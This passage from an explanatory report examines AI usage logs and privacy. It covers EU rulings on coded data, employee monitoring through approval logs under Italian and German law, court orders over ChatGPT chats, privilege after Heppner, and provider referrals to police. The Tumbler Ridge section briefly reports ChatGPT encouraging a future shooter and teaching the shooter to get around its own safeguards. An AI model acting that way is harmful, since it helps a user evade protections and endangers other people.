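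The Court decided two other points against the board. It held that opinions always relate to the people who hold them, because the two are so closely tied. It also held, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collecting organisation's position when it collects the data. The board therefore had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court sent the case back to the lower court. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU bodies, but the Court interprets their definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

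Under the ruling, a firm that gives an outside researcher an AI log with random codes in place of names, and keeps the key to those codes from the researcher, may be giving the researcher anonymous data. The firm itself still holds personal data and has to tell its employees about the researcher.

#### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing its reading of the ruling into the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Millendorf reports in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the draft added three sentences to the definition of personal data. In substance, information would not be personal for an organisation that can't itself identify the person, and would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them. The last part went further than the Court, which had held that data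 can indirectly become personal for a company that gives it to someone able to identify people.

The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler rules but opposed this change, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. The member states' draft from February 2026, described in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, also removed the new definition. On 21 October the member states agreed their position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). That position keeps the existing definition but, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains, adds an Article 25a on when coded data is personal. The article follows the 2025 ruling and draft guidance from the data protection authorities, under which the same data can be personal for a company and the contractors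 that process it for the company, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

The privacy group noyb considers even this a narrowing of the law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's warning that user IDs and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. The worry about companies deciding for themselves is well founded, because outsiders can rarely check what else a recipient knows. The exclusion of IDs and addresses matters less for an employer's log, since the employer has the key. Another part of the package could affect the clerk more. According to noyb, it would presume that companies developing or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data for it, including old chats. That would make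 it easier for a company to justify training a model on records collected for another reason.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must agree on its own position before negotiations can start, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* noted in October.

### The clerk's five lines

The table applies the current definition to the five log lines from the clerk's firm, assuming the firm is in the EU. The researcher is independent of the firm, knows which firm the log comes from, and receives one line at a time with no key.

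| Line | Personal data for the firm? | Personal data for the researcher? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance event | Yes, about the operations manager who approved the system, but not about the clerk | Probably, if the firm's website names the manager | Leaving out the approver, or registering an assistant that only the clerk uses |
| Run event | Yes, because sign-in records can link run 7f31 to the clerk | Probably not | Adding her email address, or destroying every link between runs and users |
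| Usage metadata | Yes, since it names her account | Probably, because a firm of 40 is likely to have only one payroll clerk | Replacing the account with a new random code for each session |
| Derived signal | Yes, and it is health data | Probably not | Attaching her job title, or sending it to somebody who knows whose run it was |
| Content | Yes, and it is health data | Yes, since her leave record is stored with the prompt | Very little; even without the record, her own words may identify her |

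The first row contains the least information about the clerk, but it is still personal data about the manager who approved the AI system. This is a minor matter, since a manager who approves a system should expect the firm to record it, but it means the claim "our governance log contains no personal data" is often untrue.

The derived signal is personal data even if it is wrong. If the software had labelled a question about a colleague's leave as "pregnancy", the clerk could demand a correction, but she would first have to learn that the label existed.

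The researcher's column also depends on the lines arriving separately. Runs, labels and prompts all carry the number 7f31. Suppose the researcher receives the run event and the derived signal together, and then interviews the clerk about a fault she noticed just after two o'clock that afternoon. The researcher can use the time to find the run and the run's number to find the label, and so now holds data about the health of a known person without having received any new record from the firm.

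The firm could probably take the run event and the derived signal outside the GDPR by deleting the stored content, destroying every other link between run 7f31 and the clerk, and making the times less precise. It wouldn't then have to collect identifying details again just to answer her requests about her data. But it couldn't tell her whether the agent had opened her leave record on somebody else's instructions.

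## Employees whose AI use is logged

The GDPR gives the payroll clerk much the same rights over her log entries as it gives a customer. But a customer who dislikes a company's logging can usually go elsewhere, whereas the clerk's employer assigns her work, judges it and sets her pay. Employees also appear in AI logs more often than most people, because they build the systems, use them and approve what agents do.

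### How an approval log changes the work

In 1993 the information scholar Philip Agre argued that computers can track work only after somebody has reorganised it into steps that a computer can record. Agre called this process "capture". Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, extend the idea to the records that organisations keep so that others can hold them to account for their algorithmic systems. If the clerk's firm set up a log of human approvals, Agre's five phases might look like this:

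1. *Analysis.* The firm studies how staff check the agent's work and picks out what software can record: a request, a decision and the time of each.
2. *Articulation.* It decides how these fit together. The agent makes a request, one person answers, and the agent acts only on a yes.
3. *Imposition.* It makes staff follow this pattern, partly through instructions and partly through software that stops the agent until somebody clicks "approve".
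4. *Instrumentation.* The software starts logging, and staff adjust their behaviour to what it logs.
5. *Elaboration.* The firm analyses the log, combines it with other records and changes what it collects.

The log is kept to check the AI agent, but it also records how long employees take to respond. Anyone with the entries for 6 October can see that the clerk answered the agent's request in eight seconds. That is enough time to approve opening her own record, but not to check a payroll run for 40 people. If she rang a colleague before answering a difficult request, the log would show the long delay but not the call.

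Staff can also adapt to the measurement. They can wait a minute before clicking if the firm treats quick approvals as careless, or stop reading the requests if it treats slow ones as inefficient. Both make the log worse evidence of human oversight. Chappidi and colleagues describe similar behavior around office attendance, where some employees swiped their cards at the door and left soon afterwards. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours.

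### A survey of 100 practitioners

Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals to find out whether such effects occur in practice. Using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, they screened 400 people with experience in software development and invited those who reported working with or managing algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience in their roles.

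| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Employees changed their behaviour after record-keeping began | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade it | 23% |
| Reuse of the data is a concern | 18% |

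Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 considered the changes positive. Some described colleagues becoming more careful with documentation, while others described colleagues becoming depressed or less focused. One mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another respondent had seen people alter data in bulk to meet their targets, then change it back after the audit. The auditors therefore received false records, which should worry supporters of record-keeping as much as its critics.

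Almost half the respondents worked for organisations that used records to monitor staff, but fewer than a fifth worried about records being reused. People may underestimate the risk, or some organisations may have intended to monitor staff from the start, in which case the monitoring wasn't reuse. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct.

The survey's respondents also volunteered, and they described their own employers and colleagues without any independent check. Even in a random sample of 100, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true figure of about 16% to 32%. The systems included software for hiring, purchasing and logistics, so the results don't specifically measure reactions to logs of prompts or AI agents. The survey is reasonable evidence that these effects happen, but weak evidence of how common they are.

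Chappidi and colleagues conclude that accountability capture is a process of surveillance, partly because people who know others may examine their records start policing themselves. They don't think this is always wrong. Outsiders usually can't see how an organisation works without seeing something of its employees, and in high-stakes jobs such as flying aircraft, that visibility may be desirable. They object to monitoring that is unnecessary or disproportionate, and think people in low-paid or insecure jobs are most at risk.

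On privacy, they apply Nissenbaum's test and warn that organisations may collect too much data at first and narrow the collection later. But removing data has drawbacks too. A British police force deleted images of people its face recognition system had not matched, which made it harder to check whether the system was fair.

### From a dashboard to a performance measure

Suppose the clerk's firm builds a dashboard to check its AI provider's bill. In an invented month, three of its rows look like this:

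| Employee | Sessions | Median time to approve a request | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 6 | 41 seconds | 12% |
| Colleague A | 34 | 4 seconds | 0% |
| Colleague B | 21 | 9 seconds | 3% |

A manager who has to justify the cost of the subscription might conclude that the clerk is slow to adopt AI and that Colleague A is an ideal user. But the clerk may handle the unusual cases, may have been away for hospital appointments, or may have stopped asking questions when she learned that the firm stored them. Colleague A may be approving everything without reading it, so whoever oversees the agent should probably worry about Colleague A first.

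The dashboard contains nothing that anyone typed, but the manager can turn it into a performance ranking just by sorting a column. If employees then learn that sessions count in their favour, they can split one question across five sessions, and the firm will pay for the extra four.

### Italian rules on email metadata

Article 4 of Italy's Workers' Statute of 1970 covers tools that make it possible to monitor staff remotely, even if no manager has used them that way. An employer may use such tools only for listed purposes, such as safety at work or protecting company assets, and only with a union agreement or permission from a public authority. There is an exception for tools that employees use to do their work.

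Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 6 giugno 2024* (2024) explains how long Italian employers can keep metadata from employees' email. This metadata includes addresses, times, message sizes and sometimes subject lines, but not the text of messages. An employer can normally keep it for up to 21 days to make the email system work, or longer if it can show that its technical circumstances require this. Otherwise, keeping everyone's metadata for longer generally requires a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate, because it may let the employer monitor employees indirectly. The document is guidance and creates no new duties.

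The exception for work tools doesn't cover all email logs, even though email is a work tool. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision against the regional government of Lombardy, explains that software collects the metadata whether or not employees notice or want it, and the employer still has it after an employee deletes the message. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI logs, since the clerk needs the assistant to do her job but doesn't need a year's record of when she used it.

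Lombardy had kept email metadata for 90 days and web browsing logs for a year, at first without a union agreement. It argued that Microsoft had set the 90-day period, that the unions hadn't asked to negotiate, and that it had never used the logs to check an employee's behaviour. The authority accepted that neither of two disciplinary cases had started from the logs, but still fined the region €50,000, including €5,000 for keeping old technical-support requests too long. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) points out that the potential to monitor employees is enough for Article 4 to apply.

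Lombardy's best technical defence was that it had divided the browsing data among three suppliers. One held the browsing records by network address, another could match an address to a computer, and the third could match the computer to an employee. No supplier could identify an employee on its own, but all three worked for the region, which could have them combine the data. Union consent also doesn't make every log lawful. The region eventually signed union agreements, but the authority still found the browsing logs disproportionate, partly because they could reveal employees' private lives.

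Some lawyers think the authority applies Article 4 too broadly. In March 2026 it fined an insurance company €50,000 after a former employee complained about the company's response to a request for his data, according to Simmons & Simmons' *What changes for data controllers after the Italian DPA's decision* (2026). The company had told the authority that it kept backups of former employees' mailboxes for five years (Garante Privacy, 2026). Portolano Cavallo's *Corporate email and employee rights* criticises the authority for treating email backups and browsing logs as monitoring tools without properly considering the exception for work tools. The criticism has some force, because nobody can run an email system without logs, but it supports keeping data for 21 days more than it supports keeping it for five years.

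In May 2026 the authority, Garante Privacy, also ruled on derived signals. The case involved software that analysed employees' messages for signs of stress and could give their employer an aggregate report, according to Mondaq's *Analysis of work related stress using AI*. The developer, Myndoor, said it had never matched workers' names to the data (Garante Privacy, 2026). The authority relied mainly on a rule that bars employers from collecting facts irrelevant to a person's ability to do the job. A label such as "employee health, pregnancy" would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

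### German works councils and the AI Act

German employees can elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides can't agree. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), a case about Microsoft's Office 365, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) confirmed that a device qualifies if it is objectively capable of collecting and recording such information, whatever the employer intends. Both sides agreed that Office 365 met this test but disputed which works council should negotiate. The court chose the company-wide council because a central administrator could track usage at every site.

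Bitkom's *Stellungnahme zur Mitbestimmung* (2023), a submission from the digital industry's trade association, proposes that the law cover only data that employers use for monitoring. Almost all modern software can record its users, so the current test gives works councils a say over very ordinary tools. But under Bitkom's version, the clerk's colleagues would have no say over the dashboard until a manager had used it against somebody, and they might never find out that this had happened.

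The court's ruling in Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017) is even more relevant to dashboards. An insurer with 38 claims offices wanted to measure how many tasks and calls each claims handler dealt with, how long the calls lasted and how much work was outstanding. Software would compare each person with the group's average. The scheme had many safeguards:

- only the handler and the group leader could see personal figures, and only if they differed from the average by a set margin, such as 20% for calls answered;
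- access to the figures expired after 12 or 26 weeks;
- an unusual figure did not count against anybody by itself.

The court nevertheless struck the scheme down. It held that permanently recording and evaluating the main steps of people's work, throughout their working hours, was a serious intrusion that the insurer's interests did not justify. The scheme used only quantities, so the case is strong evidence that leaving out content does not prevent surveillance. A log of six AI sessions a month would intrude much less. But if the clerk came to do most of her work through an agent, the agent's run events would closely resemble the insurer's statistics.

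The EU's AI Act gives employees less power. Under Article 26(7), an employer must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk AI system at work. The article doesn't require their agreement or specifically mention the system's logs. For AI used in employment, this duty and the logging duties will start in December 2027. The Act's high-risk uses include monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, so the duty could cover an AI system that rated staff from their usage logs, but not an ordinary spreadsheet that did the same.

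### What employers need to know

Employers have good reasons to keep some of these records. Lombardy used its logs to look for infected computers, stolen data and intruders, and chose to keep them for a year partly because of studies of how security incidents develop. A firm that promises a regulator that people approve its agent's payments needs evidence of the approvals, including names if it wants to catch careless approvers. Customers whose data an agent discloses will want to know who allowed it. The records can also protect employees. After the misdirected email, the log would show that the software, not the clerk, had approved sending it, and had done so automatically.

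These needs rarely require a manager to see a named employee's activity. Garante Privacy ordered the Lombardy region to encrypt employees' names, restrict access to a few authorised people, and delete or anonymise browsing logs after 90 days. After a security alert, staff must first examine a whole unit's data and look at an individual computer only if that fails. The clerk's firm could separate its records in a similar way.

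| Need | What the firm could keep | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the bill | Monthly totals for the whole firm | Managers |
| Proving human oversight | Each decision, with the approver's role and a code in place of a name | Auditors |
| Investigating an intrusion | Accounts and times, with encrypted names, for 90 days | Security staff, after a defined alert |
| Finding who approved a harmful action | The key that links codes to names | An independent keyholder, one case at a time |

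Reilly's ban on recording individual employees' use would keep all but the first row out of the public register, so the firm would need a separate log. As with the register, roles would hide little in such a small firm, so the choice of keyholder matters more. Lombardy's experience suggests that the keyholder shouldn't be a contractor who has to follow the employer's instructions. A works council or an outside auditor with the right to refuse would be better.

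The firm could also check its human oversight without timing anyone. With the staff's knowledge, the software could occasionally insert a harmless test request that a careful reader would refuse, and report only how many tests the staff caught as a group. An auditor would learn more about whether people read the requests from a score of 17 out of 20 than from the fact that the clerk once took eight seconds.

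## Oversight records used by courts, police and others

An employer can divide its log between managers, auditors and an independent keyholder, but the arrangement binds only the people who accepted it. Someone suing the firm never did, and neither did a detective. Function creep, the use of records for purposes other than those for which somebody collected them, usually takes three steps:

1. A record exists, often for a good reason such as finding faults.
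2. Somebody with power or a legal claim learns about it.
3. The original purpose does not bind that person.

Privacy notices tend to obscure the third step. If the payroll clerk's firm tells its staff that it keeps prompts only to find faults, that promise covers only the firm's own behaviour. It does not bind a judge, and if one orders the firm to produce the prompts, the firm has little choice but to obey. The Fourth Amendment restrains the police at this step, but it does little for people whose chats become evidence in a lawsuit between companies.

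Records can also reach the police without a court order. The police may seize a copy from the user, or the provider may decide to contact them.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined the case (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's past answers, which might reproduce their articles. But OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it, so some of the possible evidence was disappearing.

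In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and numerous privacy laws. By May OpenAI still had not told the court whether it would set those chats aside voluntarily. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

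According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered developers who used OpenAI's models without a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI stored the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to lift the order. He refused in June, calling it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is probably true of some users, but people also delete chats about illnesses and marriages, and the order required OpenAI to keep those too.

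The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also requires OpenAI to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the publishers listed. If the clerk had asked about her leave on a personal ChatGPT account in July 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, OpenAI would probably still have it, unless she was in one of the exempt countries.

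### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Press accounts often confuse this order with a later one, which made OpenAI give chats to the other side.

| | Order to preserve | Order to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | Late 2025; Stein upheld it in January 2026 |
| What OpenAI had to do | Keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted | Remove identifying details from a sample and hand it over |
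| Which chats | Chats due for deletion, from about April to September 2025 | 20 million consumer chats, picked at random from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| Who could read them | A small team at OpenAI | The plaintiffs' outside lawyers and technical consultants |

Ending the first order therefore did not help the people in the sample. Anyone who had used ChatGPT in those two years could be in it, even if they had never deleted a chat.

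In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI says it offered either to search the sample for chats that might contain text from the Times or to supply general data on how people had used ChatGPT. The second option would have provided derived signals instead of content. The Times rejected both. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, Wang also rejected the search, because even chats that reproduced no articles could be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without a licence. If a company argues that people mostly use its product for purposes that don't compete with newspapers, its opponents need to see some ordinary use.

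Stein agreed with Wang. He found three safeguards sufficient: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting who could see the chats. He also considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls are secretly recorded, because users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Almost six months later, the Supreme Court gave much less weight to voluntary sharing in *Chatrie*, but that case was about police searches.

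OpenAI (2025) objected in a December brief that Wang had also ordered it to give the same sample of 20 million logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected books and articles. According to Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026), OpenAI had only recently discovered these logs.

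OpenAI has argued that its users have no stake in the case and no opportunity to defend their information. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes a filing in which OpenAI also accused the publishers of hypocrisy for withholding their own employees' chat logs because they might contain sensitive information. *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* reports that the Times told Fox News no user's privacy was at risk, since OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats. That claim is too strong, because a chat can identify its author without containing a name. But the danger to any one user is small, because the readers are lawyers looking for copied articles under a court's supervision.

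OpenAI also has its own reasons to keep the chats from the publishers. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. OpenAI denies violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial.

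If OpenAI had kept only state records, the publishers could have learned which models were in service and when OpenAI added the filter, but not what ChatGPT had told its users. They could have tested old models, if OpenAI still had them, but those tests would not have shown how often ordinary users received copied text. This would have been better for users but much worse for the publishers. OpenAI might have benefited most, which is a reason to be wary when a company defends content-free logs purely as a protection for its users.

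### Conversations seized from a user

In November 2025, FBI agents with a warrant searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. The material they seized included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. Heppner had used Claude to outline his defence after he learned he was under investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the results with them. They argued that the documents were confidential.

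In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between people and their lawyers, did not cover Heppner's chats with Claude. Judge Rakoff considered it sufficient that Claude is not a lawyer. He added that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality because, under Anthropic's privacy policy, the company collected inputs and outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to others, including government authorities. The purpose of the chats was harder to decide. If Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. A separate protection for work done to prepare for a lawsuit did not apply because the lawyers had not directed the work.

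Rakoff also cited Stein's ruling that people have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily disclose to an AI company. Stein was ruling on an anonymised sample of chats in a copyright suit. Six weeks later, Rakoff used that reasoning to help decide whether prosecutors could read a named defendant's plans for his own trial.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that it would strip privilege from a defendant who used an AI translator. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the result on the ground that the user is talking to somebody other than a lawyer. Fliegauf and Walsh-Rogalski (2026), in *Attorney-client privilege in the AI era*, contrast the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan protected the AI material of a litigant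 who had no lawyer. The two rulings are compatible, since someone without a lawyer has to prepare the case alone.

A log with only state records would have made almost no difference to Heppner, because investigators found the documents in his home. Likewise, if the clerk saves the AI agent's answer on her laptop, investigators could find it there whatever the log contains. Heppner's claim to confidentiality would have been stronger if Anthropic had collected no content, but he would still have faced the objection that Claude isn't a lawyer.

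### The account that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. On 10 February 2026 the teenager killed eight people, including five pupils at the local school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards.

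OpenAI said it refers a user to the police only if there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had seen no such risk. It also said excessive reporting raises privacy concerns and can cause distress, for instance when officers arrive unannounced at someone's home, as CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports.

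Critics drew opposite lessons. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, the psychologist Tracy Vaillancourt calls the decision "a missed opportunity", while the lawyer Cynthia Khoo warns against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". The police had also missed chances to intervene. They knew about the teenager's mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home that were later returned. A report from OpenAI would have been one more warning, and it might have led the police to take the others more seriously, but nobody can be sure.

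British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The suit also alleges that the company never delivered the safety reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Canada's AI minister had summoned OpenAI's officials to Ottawa soon after the shooting. Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that the federal government was still saying in late September that the case raised "serious questions". No Canadian law requiring AI companies to report dangerous users appears to have followed.

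A log with only state records would have contained nothing about violence, and software that didn't read content could not have flagged the account, so there would have been no ban and no staff debate. The outcome for the victims would probably have been the same, since the ban did not prevent the attack, but they would have lost the chance of somebody calling the police.

A single line saying that OpenAI flagged the account for violence, reviewed it and banned it in June 2025 would support much of the lawsuit's claim that the company knew. But judging whether OpenAI made a reasonable decision requires the chats, and so does finding faults in the chatbot. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) includes ChatGPT's advice, "You can still be twisted", followed by "Just be clever about it." Vennavally-Rao adds that the chatbot taught the shooter how to get around its own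 safeguards. Oversight of AI is supposed to find such failures, and a record of versions and approvals would not have revealed this one.

Like a legal duty to report, the suit could encourage providers to monitor less. It could also encourage those that keep monitoring to report more people.

### The diary that Anthropic reported

A few days after British Columbia sued OpenAI, Anthropic reported one of its users. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) says that a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office. She allegedly mentioned a new gun the next day. Software flagged the conversation, and a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it, according to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’*. Deputies arrested her at home. She told them that she used Claude as a kind of diary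 and reportedly denied intending an attack (RMF24, *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*, in Polish). No court has yet decided whether she is guilty.

The charge depends on a law against written threats made "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". That wording would be hard to apply to a paper diary in a locked drawer, but it fits a chat with Claude more easily because Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged conversations. The system that detected the threat may therefore also help make writing it a crime.

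A state record would have shown that the model was working normally on both days. Anthropic's reading of the chat made the people at the sheriff's office much safer if she was planning an attack, but it also led to a felony charge, even if she was only venting. Anthropic had to choose before anyone could know which was true, and the mention of a gun makes its choice easier to defend.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes several similar cases. Police in San Antonio arrested a man in August over queries to Claude about shooting at a school. The same month, Anthropic reported a user in San Francisco who had threatened its chief executive, but the police made no arrest. OpenAI reported a Florida man who had written about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats and received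 eight years' probation.

These are only the cases that reached the press, so they don't show how often providers send the police to harmless people. Anthropic's report on government requests lists no emergency requests from the police in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't count Anthropic's own referrals to the police. Providers could publish how many users they report and how many of those cases lead to charges. These figures would contain no content and would help test the complaints that companies watch too much and that they do too little.

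### Whether people ask less

Stories like these may discourage people from asking sensitive questions. The best-known evidence for this comes from the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, who published *Chilling Effects* in 2016. Penney took 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, and compared their monthly views before and after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. In simplified form, the method fits this equation to the data:

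views = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T)

Here t is the month, T is the month of the disclosures, and D is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards. The value of c shows any immediate change in views, and d shows any change in the trend. Both were negative. Views had been rising before the disclosures, but then dropped by roughly a fifth and kept falling.

The result has other possible explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably made more people read about terrorism that spring, so some decline by summer would have been normal. Readers were also moving to mobile phones, and the page counts available at the time largely missed mobile visits. This shift could explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one, and it should have affected articles on other subjects too. Penney compared several groups of articles for this reason, and the terrorism articles stood out.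 Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar pattern on Google, where people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

The studies make it likely that fear of surveillance changes what some people look up, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They also measured reactions to a government agency, not to an employer or an AI company. People may worry less about a chatbot, because they tend to talk frankly to computers. The woman in Florida, for example, was reportedly still using Claude as a diary more than a year after the dispute over deleted chats became public. But people may also worry more, because a question typed into a chatbot usually reveals more than a visit to an encyclopedia page.

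Usage figures can't settle whether storing prompts deters people from asking questions, because logs don't include the questions people decide not to ask. A large employer could randomly split its staff into two groups, tell one that it stores their prompts for a year and the other that it deletes them overnight, do as it said, and compare the topics each group asks about. But software would have to read the questions to sort them by topic.

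### Deletion dates, limits on reuse and an AI privilege

Automatic deletion is the most dependable of the controls, provided that it happens before a dispute begins. In 2025, a court order overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion limit for more than four months. But the order couldn't bring back chats that OpenAI had already erased, and it didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, makes the general point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn’t be collecting all this data". Automatic deletion also destroys evidence that an investigator may need later.

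Limits on secondary use have a mixed record. The protective order in the copyright case lets only a small group of lawyers and consultants see the sample, but it didn't stop the court from giving the sample to a second set of plaintiffs. OpenAI promises to use the deleted chats it still holds only to meet legal obligations. This rules out using them for training or advertising, but a subpoena or warrant would create a new legal obligation. European law restricts reuse more strictly but still allows new uses that a law authorises. A statutory limit, like the one on cockpit recordings, would be stronger than a company's promise because it could also bind the courts.

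The third proposal is a legal privilege for AI conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for one in June 2025, soon after the preservation order, and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or a doctor. No US court has adopted a general AI privilege, and *Heppner* was a setback. Rakoff quoted an article by Ira Robbins, *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which argues that recognised privileges require "a trusting human relationship", for example with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. An AI system has no licence that could be revoked, but lawmakers could get around this objection by placing the duties on the company, which would have to give up training on the conversations and sharing them freely.

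Unlike the other two controls, a privilege would also protect copies outside the provider's systems, such as the documents in Heppner's home. It probably wouldn't prevent referrals to the police, since many US states already let or require therapists to warn people whom a patient threatens. It would have affected the copyright case much more. If each user held the privilege, the publishers might never have seen the 20 million chats, which would have spared OpenAI from evidence against it.

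A narrower privilege could cover only conversations in which people seek legal or medical help. The clerk's question about her pregnancy and leave might qualify on both grounds. But applying the privilege to millions of stored chats would require a person or software to read them first.
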